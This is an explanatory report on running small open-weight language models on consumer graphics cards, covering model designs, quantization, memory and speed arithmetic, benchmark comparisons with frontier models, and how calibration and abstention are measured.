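# Small open-weight language models on consumer graphics cards: what they can do and whether they admit uncertainty

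## What local models are and what admitting uncertainty means

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole word or a piece of one. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred steps. The model computes these probabilities from the text so far using its parameters, or weights, which IBM describes as the numerical settings a model learns during training. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Inkling, a large model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion. From here on, "small model" means one with fewer than 35 billion.

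A local model is a language model that runs on hardware its user controls, such as a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. Most people instead use language models through an app, which sends their text to the provider's computers and returns the answer. Running a model locally requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few well-known models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. A user trying to find out what such a model knows can therefore inspect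 every weight but cannot look up whether a particular fact was in the training text.

### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

Small models come in two main designs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. Each layer has 32 experts, which are parallel blocks of parameters. When a token reaches a layer, a small component called the router scores every expert. The four experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts. Because each layer skips the other 28 experts, the model uses only about 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token.

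Developers often put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. In "Gemma 4 26B A4B", "26B" is the rounded total and "A4B" means roughly 4 billion parameters are active. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, the 26B A4B version runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. The design saves time but not memory, because all 25.2 billion parameters still have to be stored.

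A model's total parameter count also seems to govern how many facts it holds. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that sends each token through its middle layers three times, which adds computation without adding parameters. The company also built a research version in which the number of passes can vary. More passes raised its scores on tests that require tracking material across a long text, but not on tests of factual knowledge. This is a developer's measurement of its own model, though it fits with OpenAI's remark that gpt-oss-20b falls behind the larger gpt-oss model on knowledge-heavy questions because of its size. If this holds generally, a small model of either design will get questions it cannot answer more often than a large one, so how it behaves on them matters more.

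### Post-training and reasoning mode

Training starts with a long pass over text. The text for gpt-oss-20b ran to trillions of tokens, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Gemma 4's cutoff is January 2025. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI used it to teach the gpt-oss models to work through problems step by step, operate tools such as a web browser, and refuse some kinds of request. Developers can also use it to reward or discourage the reply "I don't know". Some developers publish a model at several stages. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced each of its three small models in a base version, an "instruct" version that follows instructions, and a reasoning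 version, so anyone can compare the same model before and after post-training.

In reasoning mode, a model writes out its working at length before answering. Users of gpt-oss-20b choose low, medium or high reasoning by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. Gemma 4 has a switch that turns reasoning on or off. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen research lab, has reasoning on by default, at the highest of three levels.

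That default can make the model slow. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that he waited 21 minutes for one drawing while the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning off, the drawing took 137 seconds and came out worse.

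The effect is much larger in arithmetic. Willison (2026) had a compressed copy of the same model add pairs of numbers of up to 13 digits and write each sum in words. With reasoning off, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right (about 24%). At the medium reasoning level, it got 167 of 169. The second run was small, with one pair for each combination of lengths, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Whether Qwen3.8-27B can answer a question therefore depends partly on its reasoning setting, and a claim about what the model knows means little unless that setting is reported.

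### The current families

These are the main small models as of December 2026, newest first.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Type | Licence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26.4B (3.4B active) | mixture-of-experts, looped | Apache 2.0 | November 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B | dense | Apache 2.0 | August 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | dense | Apache 2.0 | August 2026 |
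| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B | Google DeepMind | 5.1B, 8B, 12B, 30.7B | dense | Apache 2.0 | April 2026; 12B later |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google DeepMind | 25.2B (3.8B active) | mixture-of-experts | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral AI | 3B, 8B, 14B | dense | Apache 2.0 | December 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 20.9B (3.6B active) | mixture-of-experts | Apache 2.0 | August 2025 |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral AI | 24B | dense | Apache 2.0 | January 2025 |

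WaveSpeed's *What Is Google Gemma 4?* dates the launch to 2 April 2026. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, lists four sizes, which do not include the 12B. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". Much of each model consists of lookup tables that take little computation, so E2B behaves in some respects like a model with 2.3 billion parameters, although it stores 5.1 billion.

The licence column barely varies, which is fairly new. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and further training without a separate agreement (Faisal 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). Google attached additional terms to earlier Gemma models, and Meta released its older Llama models under its own licence. A developer's larger models sometimes have stricter licences. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but attached restrictions to the 2.4-trillion-parameter Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba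 Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

A model's name can be misleading about its size. Mistral Small 3 had 24 billion parameters (The Decoder, *New Mistral Small 3 does more with less under Apache license*). Its successor, Mistral Small 4, has 119 billion (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*), well over the limit. Mistral AI's newer small models are called Ministral.

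Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with about 3 billion active, are borderline cases. A strict reading of "fewer than 35 billion" excludes them, but people run them on much the same machines as the models in the table, so evidence about them is useful as long as it is labeled as borderline. The Qwen3.8 generation seems to have been released without such a model. Users were asking for one in *Qwen3.8 35B A3B model, please, please, please*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, which hosts the download.

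### Confidence, calibration, abstention and coverage

Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that it reliably produces the right answer when asked.

Confidence is a number that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right. A tester can calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or ask the model to state a percentage. The tester can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true", which researchers call P(True). These methods can give different results. For example, token probabilities depend partly on wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which makes each look doubtful even though they are the same answer.

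A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten factual questions. On five of them its confidence is 80%, and it gets four right. On the other five its confidence is 40%, and it gets two right. This model is well calibrated at both levels, though ten questions would be far too few to establish that about a real model. If it had reported 95% confidence on all ten and got the same six right, it would be badly overconfident.

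Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be known. If the first model abstains whenever its confidence is below a confidence threshold, t, of 50%, it answers five of the ten questions. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, drops from 100% to 50%. It gives up two right answers and avoids three wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking, so no single value of t suits everyone.

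For comparison, another model also declines five questions but picks them at random. The last column of the table gives the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Behaviour on the ten questions | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
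| Declines the five low-confidence questions | 50% | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 17% |
| Declines five at random (typical result) | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 29% |

Random abstention does not depend on what the model knows, yet it cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 29%. Accuracy on the answered questions stays at 60%. A falling hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless accuracy on the answered questions also rises. Good calibration does not prove self-knowledge either. A model that reported 60% confidence on all ten questions would be perfectly calibrated overall, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

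It is an open question whether small models decline the questions they would have answered incorrectly or simply decline more often when the prompt encourages it.

### Unknown answers, missing answers and refusals

People use "the model wouldn't answer" for three situations that have little in common.

In one case, the question has an answer that the model lacks. The training data of gpt-oss-20b stops in June 2024, so it should not be expected to name the winner of the 2026 football World Cup. A search tool or a larger model could supply the answer, and until one does, "I don't know" is the right reply. The failure is to invent an answer, as talkie did. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained this 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. When Willison asked it to generate an SVG (a modern image format) of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that such an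 SVG "was generated in 1860" and described the pelican's posture. This is one anecdote about an odd model, but invented answers are typically this fluent and specific.

Other questions have no answer. Someone may ask in which year Einstein won a second Nobel Prize, when he won only one, or ask for the delivery date in a contract that doesn't mention one. A larger model couldn't find an answer either, and the right reply explains what is wrong with the question. A model can often spot the problem from the question or the document, without estimating what it knows. Success on these questions is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle questions that have answers it doesn't know.

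Refusing a harmful request is also different from admitting uncertainty. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the relevant chemistry in its parameters; it declines because its developer trained it to. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse illicit advice, and Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 keeps "unjustified refusals low". That claim concerns safety behaviour, not whether Gemma 4 admits ignorance. The two kinds of reply can read almost alike, so a test that counts every "I can't help with that" as abstention will mistake safety refusals for admissions of uncertainty.

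Abstention matters more on a local model because no provider filters the output or watches for errors. OpenAI warns that it cannot add protections to the gpt-oss models or revoke access to them after release. Unless the user builds another check, the model's own "I don't know" is their only warning that it could be wrong.

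## Fitting a model onto a consumer graphics card

Someone who runs a model without a provider has to find hardware for it. The scarce resource is the graphics card's own memory (VRAM), and gaming cards usually have between 8 and 32 GB. The user has to choose a model, how many bits to use for each parameter, the longest conversation to leave room for, and a program to run the model.

### Model size and number of bits

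Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that size, the 27 billion weights in Qwen3.8-27B take up 54 GB, far more than any gaming card holds. Popular AI, a hardware blog that earns commission on the cards it links to, lists a common download of the same model at 17.1 GB (*Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, 2026). That works out to about 5 bits per weight.

Quantization achieves this by rounding. The program that makes the file splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block one shared number, its scale. For example, a block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.07 and 0.70. Four bits are enough to encode the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the program divides the largest weight by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then stores 1, −3, 1 and 7, along with the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each whole number by the scale to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and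 0.7. These are close to the originals, though 0.12 and 0.07 have become the same number.

Real blocks are larger, but makers keep them fairly small because one big weight makes the rounding less accurate for the rest of its block. If the last weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. However, each block needs its own scale, so smaller blocks take up more space. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight. For the 8-bit layers of one compressed model hosted by FriendliAI, the maker tried using a scale for every 128 weights instead of one for a whole channel. This version matched the original model's output probabilities more closely and took up about half a gigabyte more. The maker does not claim that users would notice the difference.

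Makers can also leave the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, which adds roughly 7 GB to a "4-bit" copy of Qwen3.8-27B in another build on FriendliAI. File size is a better guide than the format label to whether a model will fit, because files with the same label can differ in size. Popular AI lists an "IQ4_XS" file of 15.7 GB, while ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) lists one of 13.1 GB, at 3.84 bits per weight. ByteShape, which makes quantized files, also has an 11.0 GB version at 3.23 bits.

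The same memory can therefore hold a large model at few bits per weight or a smaller model at more. Eleven gigabytes is enough for Qwen3.8-27B at 3.23 bits per weight or a 14-billion-parameter model at about 6. Which model answers better depends on how much the rounding reduces accuracy.

### Context length

The weights take the same amount of memory however long the conversation gets. The cache does not. In a standard attention layer, the model compares the current token with every earlier one. For each earlier token the layer needs a "key", which it compares with the current token, and a "value", the information that the earlier token contributes. Recomputing these at every step would waste a great deal of work, so the software saves them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size per token is:

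2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parts of a layer that do separate comparisons.

In Qwen3.8-27B, only the full-attention layers keep such a cache. Qwen lists 64 layers in 16 groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. Each of the 16 full-attention layers has 4 key-value heads, and for each token a head stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token.

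A Gated DeltaNet layer instead keeps a fixed-size grid of numbers and updates it with every token. Based on the dimensions Qwen gives, the 48 layers' grids take a total of about 75 MB at 16 bits, whether the conversation has ten tokens or two hundred thousand. A fixed-size grid cannot preserve every detail of a long text, which is presumably why every fourth layer still uses full attention.

| Length of conversation | Cache for Qwen3.8-27B | Cache if all 64 layers had full attention |
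|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.5 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 2.1 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 131,072 tokens | 8.6 GB | 34 GB |
| 262,144 tokens (the model's standard limit) | 17 GB | 69 GB |

Storing the cache at 8 bits halves these figures. A community-made version of the model, described in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, does this to fit the full 262,144-token context on a 32 GB RTX 5090.

Reasoning uses the cache too. The 22,276 tokens of reasoning behind Willison's pelican drawing would take up about 1.5 GB. By default, Qwen3.8-27B also keeps the reasoning from earlier replies, so the cache fills faster than it would from the visible text alone. Users short of memory can switch this off with the preserve_thinking setting.

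A card sold as 24 GB holds about 25.8 billion bytes, because card makers count in units of 1,024 while file sizes are usually given in units of 1,000. The 17.1 GB model file leaves 8.7 GB. The part of the model that handles images, the computer's display and temporary working space all need some of that. If they take 2 GB, the remaining 6.7 GB can hold roughly 100,000 tokens of conversation. It would hold about 25,000 if all 64 layers used full attention.

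### Memory bandwidth and writing speed

To write one token, a dense model has to read almost all of its weights from memory. To write the next token, it reads them all again. The arithmetic for a single token is light work for a graphics card, so the card spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the card can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

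tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A graphics card reads a prompt faster than it writes an answer because it can apply each weight to hundreds of prompt tokens at once. Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, measured both speeds on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card still popular for local models. With Qwen3.5-27B in a 17.1 GB file, the card read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second and wrote its answer at about 44 tokens per second.

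The next table shows the ceiling for a 17.1 GB file on three machines. The DGX Spark is a small NVIDIA desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling | Measured, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 55 tokens/s | 43–44 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | 105 tokens/s | 81 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 16 tokens/s | 11 |

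The measured speeds come from different testers with different settings. Bartlett's are for the older Qwen3.5-27B, though he got a similar 42 tokens per second from a slightly larger file of Qwen3.8-27B. The RTX 5090 figure is for the community-made NVFP4 version, whose file is a different size. StorageReview measured the last speed on a Dell machine with the DGX Spark's chip, using 8,192-token prompts, as reported in Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). Even so, the order is clear. The DGX Spark has four times the memory of an RTX 5090 but generates text at about a seventh of the speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* found the same weakness with another dense 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3 27B.

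Quantization speeds up writing as well as saving memory, because the card has fewer bytes to read. ByteShape ran many versions of Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with about the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090. A version at 5.12 bits per weight wrote 75 tokens per second, one at 3.84 bits wrote 90, and one at 2.56 bits wrote 116. Halving the bits from 5.12 to 2.56 raised the speed by only 55%. It saved 4.8 milliseconds per token, almost exactly the time needed to read 8.7 GB at the card's bandwidth. Just under 4 milliseconds per token did not depend on file size, so very small files gain less speed than the formula predicts.

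A long conversation also slows generation, since the full-attention layers read the whole cache for every new token. At 100,000 tokens, the cache adds 6.6 GB to the data Qwen3.8-27B reads each time, which lowers its maximum speed on an RTX 3090 from 55 tokens per second to about 40.

These speeds matter most in reasoning mode. At 44 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take almost four minutes.

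### Mixture-of-experts models and system memory

The memory bandwidth limit on generation speed is much higher for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense model of similar size. At 5 bits per weight, Gemma 4 26B A4B reads about 2.4 GB for each token, compared with 19 GB for the dense Gemma 4 31B. The 26B model still needs almost 16 GB of memory because the next token may require any of its experts.

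Bartlett measured the gain with a model slightly over the size limit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It wrote 156 to 184 tokens per second on the RTX 3090, about four times as fast as the dense 27-billion-parameter models. The bandwidth formula would allow nearly 500, but when the card reads so little data per token, other work takes most of the time.

When a model is too large for the card, some programs can leave part of it in the computer's ordinary RAM, which in a typical desktop delivers around 80 GB per second, less than a tenth of the RTX 3090's bandwidth. If 4 GB of the 17.1 GB file is in RAM, reading that part takes 50 milliseconds, while reading the 13.1 GB on the card takes 14. The maximum speed falls from 55 tokens per second to 16, even though three quarters of the model is still on the card. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* describes performance "falling off a cliff" when about half of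 a medium-sized model does not fit on a 16 GB card.

Mixture-of-experts models slow down much less when part of the model is moved to system memory, provided that part is the experts. The experts make up most of the file, but each token needs only a few of them. The attention layers, which every token needs, can stay on the card. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured the slowdown on a model that Alibaba released on 3 December 2026. The model also has a lookup table of 20 billion parameters, not included in the 35 billion in its name, so it is well over the size limit and is included here only as evidence about hardware. With the lookup table in system memory and everything else on an RTX 3090, it used 22.3 GB of graphics memory and wrote 127 tokens per second. With all the experts in system memory too, it used 3.5 GB and wrote 42 tokens per second, about as fast as a dense 27-billion-parameter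 model that fits entirely on the same card.

On a 12 GB RTX 3060, with the experts of 24 layers in system memory, the same model generated 34 tokens per second. *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up* (Bartlett, 2026) reports 20 tokens per second from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a GTX 1650, an old 4 GB card. For someone with a small card and plenty of system memory, a mixture-of-experts model may well be the better choice.

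### Several tokens from one read

Another way around the bandwidth ceiling is to generate more than one token per pass through the weights. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, describes a method called speculative decoding. A small, fast component drafts the next few tokens, say four. The main model then reads its weights once and computes its own probabilities at all four positions, much as it would for a prompt. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one the main model rejects, and replaces that one with the main model's choice. If the main model accepts the first two drafted tokens and rejects the third, a single pass yields three tokens.

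In multi-token prediction (MTP), the drafting component is part of the model. Qwen trained Qwen3.8-27B with such a component. Other methods use a separate drafting model, which takes up more memory. On Bartlett's RTX 3090, MTP raised the speed of Qwen3.6-27B from 38 tokens per second to between 61 and 64. On the RTX 5090, a separate 1.4 GB drafting model raised the speed of Qwen3.8-27B from 82 to 156 tokens per second. Because the main model checks every draft, drafting should not change its answers, so a tester can leave it on.

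InsiderLLM found that multi-token prediction slowed the mixture-of-experts Qwen 4 35B-A3B to between 82% and 98% of its normal speed. A likely reason is that each drafted token uses different experts, so checking several tokens in one pass requires reading more weights than generating a single token. NVIDIA reports a 1.6-fold speedup on earlier mixture-of-experts Qwen models, but that figure includes other optimizations.

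### Software and measured throughput

Many people run local models with llama.cpp, either directly or through an application built on it, such as Ollama. llama.cpp can split a model between the graphics card and system memory, and it suits a single user. vLLM is designed to serve many requests at once. It also supports NVFP4, a 4-bit format whose arithmetic runs in hardware on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell cards, including the RTX 50 series.

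Software greatly affects speed, even on the same card. In November 2026 the site homebrewserver.club compared two builds of llama.cpp, released five days apart, on an RTX 3090. With multi-token prediction on, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 45 tokens per second in the older build and 69 in the newer one. The site attributed the gain to the newer build being version 1.0. Bartlett repeated the test after publishing his predictions and confirmed the speed, but found that version 1.0 was not the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, which tested the model in September 2026 on machines ranging from gaming cards to a Mac Studio, concludes that memory capacity alone cannot make up for poor software. Some of the programs it tested could not run multi-token prediction in the available memory. A speed figure is therefore of little use without the program, its version and its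 settings.

Handling several requests at once raises a model's total speed, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them, but each user's speed falls. In StorageReview's tests, the Dell machine generated 11 tokens per second for one request and 35 in total for eight, or about 4 for each.

The most thorough measurements on recent gaming cards are totals of this kind. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested four models in 79 configurations with vLLM, with at least four requests at once. The next table shows their results for Qwen3-8B in NVFP4, with eight requests at once and prompts of 8,192 tokens.

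| Card | Memory | Total speed | Speed per request | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | 115 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s | 9.7 s |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 211 tokens/s | 26 tokens/s | 5.2 s |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 411 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s | 0.45 s |

The waits differ much more than the speeds, probably in part because of memory. All 36 layers of this older model keep a growing cache, which takes about 147 KB per token in total, more than twice as much as in the far larger Qwen3.8-27B. Eight prompts of this length need close to 10 GB of cache, so on a 16 GB card some requests may have to queue.

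Larger models had more trouble with long prompts. Gemma 3 12B ran on the 16 GB cards with short prompts but failed with 8,192-token ones. It should still be practical for a single user, since the weights take only 7.5 GB at 5 bits and one conversation needs a quarter of the cache that four do. Gemma 3 27B ran on the RTX 5090 at a total of 99 tokens per second for four requests. With 32,768-token prompts, the total fell to 31 tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token was 50 seconds.

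Knoop and Holtmann also compared number formats on the RTX 5090, again using Qwen3-8B with eight simultaneous requests. The 16-bit version generated 260 tokens per second. A version that stores weights at 4 bits but calculates at 16 generated 314, and NVFP4, which also calculates at 4 bits, generated 411. Faster arithmetic helps here because eight requests give the card more arithmetic to do, so a single user would benefit less.

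### What fits on cards from 8 GB to 32 GB

The sizes in this table are for about 5 bits per weight unless otherwise noted. Sizes for all models except Qwen3.8-27B are estimates based on the total number of parameters, so actual files will differ somewhat.

| Card memory | Example cards | Fits with room for a conversation | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | RTX 5060 | Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B (5 GB each) | Gemma 4 12B (7.5 GB, leaving too little for the cache) |
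| 12 GB | RTX 3060 | Gemma 4 12B (7.5 GB), Ministral 3 14B (9 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B, except at 3 bits or fewer |
| 16 GB | RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 5070 Ti | gpt-oss-20b as released, at about 4 bits; Qwen3.8-27B at 3.2 or 3.8 bits (11.0 or 13.1 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B at 5 bits (17.1 GB) |
| 24 GB | RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | Gemma 4 26B A4B (16 GB), Inkling 2 Mini (16.5 GB), Qwen3.8-27B (17.1 GB), Gemma 4 31B (19 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits (27 GB) |
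| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8-27B at 6 bits (about 20 GB), or at 4 bits with its full context | Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits (54 GB) |

Popular AI advises against buying a 16 GB card for Qwen3.8-27B, and calls 24 GB the best value and 32 GB comfortable. This advice matches the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can run on a smaller card than the table suggests if its experts are stored in system memory.

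Sometimes it is obvious that a model does not fit on the card. If the weights are too large, the program stops with an out-of-memory error, or moves part of the model to system memory and generates text slowly from the first token. If the weights fit but the cache does not, the program may fail when the user asks for a longer context, or start normally and run out of memory later. A bad setting can cause the same symptoms as a card with too little memory. When InsiderLLM forced Qwen 4's lookup table onto the RTX 3090, the speed fell from 139 tokens per second to 2, even though the heavily compressed version it used did fit.

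Other problems are easier to miss. A model with too few bits per weight still runs fast and writes fluently, but its answers are less accurate. A context limit that is too short may cut off the reasoning before any answer appears, and a careless tester could count the empty reply as an abstention. The software may also drop the beginning of a long document to stay within the limit. The model may then correctly report that the remaining text contains no delivery date, even though the date was in the dropped part.

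## What small local models can and cannot do

A good small model on a gaming card can do roughly what the world's best models could about a year earlier. It can write short programs, answer questions about a large codebase and locate objects in a photograph. It is much less dependable on long tasks that nobody checks along the way.

### The gap to the best models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models overall. The gaming-card models reached a given level of performance 6 to 12 months later, depending on the measure.

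Epoch AI calculated how large a model each card could hold at about 4 bits per weight, with room for an 8,000-token conversation. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, although no small model in its data has more than about 33 billion. It then collected scores on four measures. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. On LM Arena, people enter their own questions and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests, which at the time included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

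For each measure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the best scores overall. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1, released seven months earlier, scored 75%.

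Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, since developers cannot prepare a model for the exact questions visitors will type, but it is weak evidence because voters also reward an agreeable style. The other three figures are similar partly because one of them, the index, includes the other two tests.

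A 24 GB card can now hold a strong model together with its reasoning, because the cache can take much less memory than Epoch AI assumed in its analysis. Epoch AI reserved 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and noted that reasoning models, which can average 20,000 tokens of output, would need about 15 GiB. Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 1.3 GB for 20,000 tokens.

The data end in August 2025, with gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 among the last models. Most newer estimates cover open-weight models of every size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, which are available only through a provider, by an average of four months. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In an earlier version of the comparison, the gap was three months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months,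 based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases trailed by roughly two to six months on the day their weights came out. These models are too large for a gaming card. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters, for example, would take up about 550 GB at 4 bits each.

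The gap is also wider on tests whose questions developers could not have seen. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models of all sizes trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can use them to choose between versions of a model. The difference could also have other causes. The private tests included all the benchmarks of abstract reasoning, which may be harder for open models. Testers with secret questions also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower scores. Still, the difference is a good reason to distrust a small model's results on a well-known public test.

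Epoch AI's index includes one newer model that is borderline for a gaming card, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025). That puts it 10 to 12 months behind those two models, at the upper end of the 2025 estimate. The lag is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, which covers both o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). About a year is a reasonable working figure for the lag of small models, though it is probably longer for work that does not resemble a public benchmark.

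### Qwen3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index

Qwen3.8-27B is among the strongest models that fit on a 24 GB card, but its benchmark scores are easy to misread. Within days of its release in August 2026, it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that this equalled the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model. It was also one point below the score of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 38, according to a reply in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*.

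In November the same model scored 20. Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded much of the index between the two scores, so they measure different things.

The 52 comes from version 4.1.1 and the 20 from version 5.0.2. The top model on version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had little room left to improve, and added two harder tests of office work. It also gave more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming". According to Artificial Analysis's announcement, the next version added a harder test of command-line work and a private test of business software.

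Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes strict marking in version 5. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about long professional documents and gets credit only if its answer meets every criterion. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about a quarter of the tasks. FrontierCode, a programming test, gives no credit for a change that fails any essential check. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit to a model that breaks a rule, however much of the task it completes.

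Another test, AA-Briefcase, places each task inside a simulated business project that lasts several weeks and has thousands of files. Artificial Analysis rates the results by comparing models with one another, then converts the rating to a score:

score = (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000

The company fixed the rating of GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning), one of the strongest models of spring 2026, at 1,000, which gives it a score of only 0.25. Low totals on the new index are therefore normal, and a total of 20 does not mean that the model fails 80% of ordinary requests.

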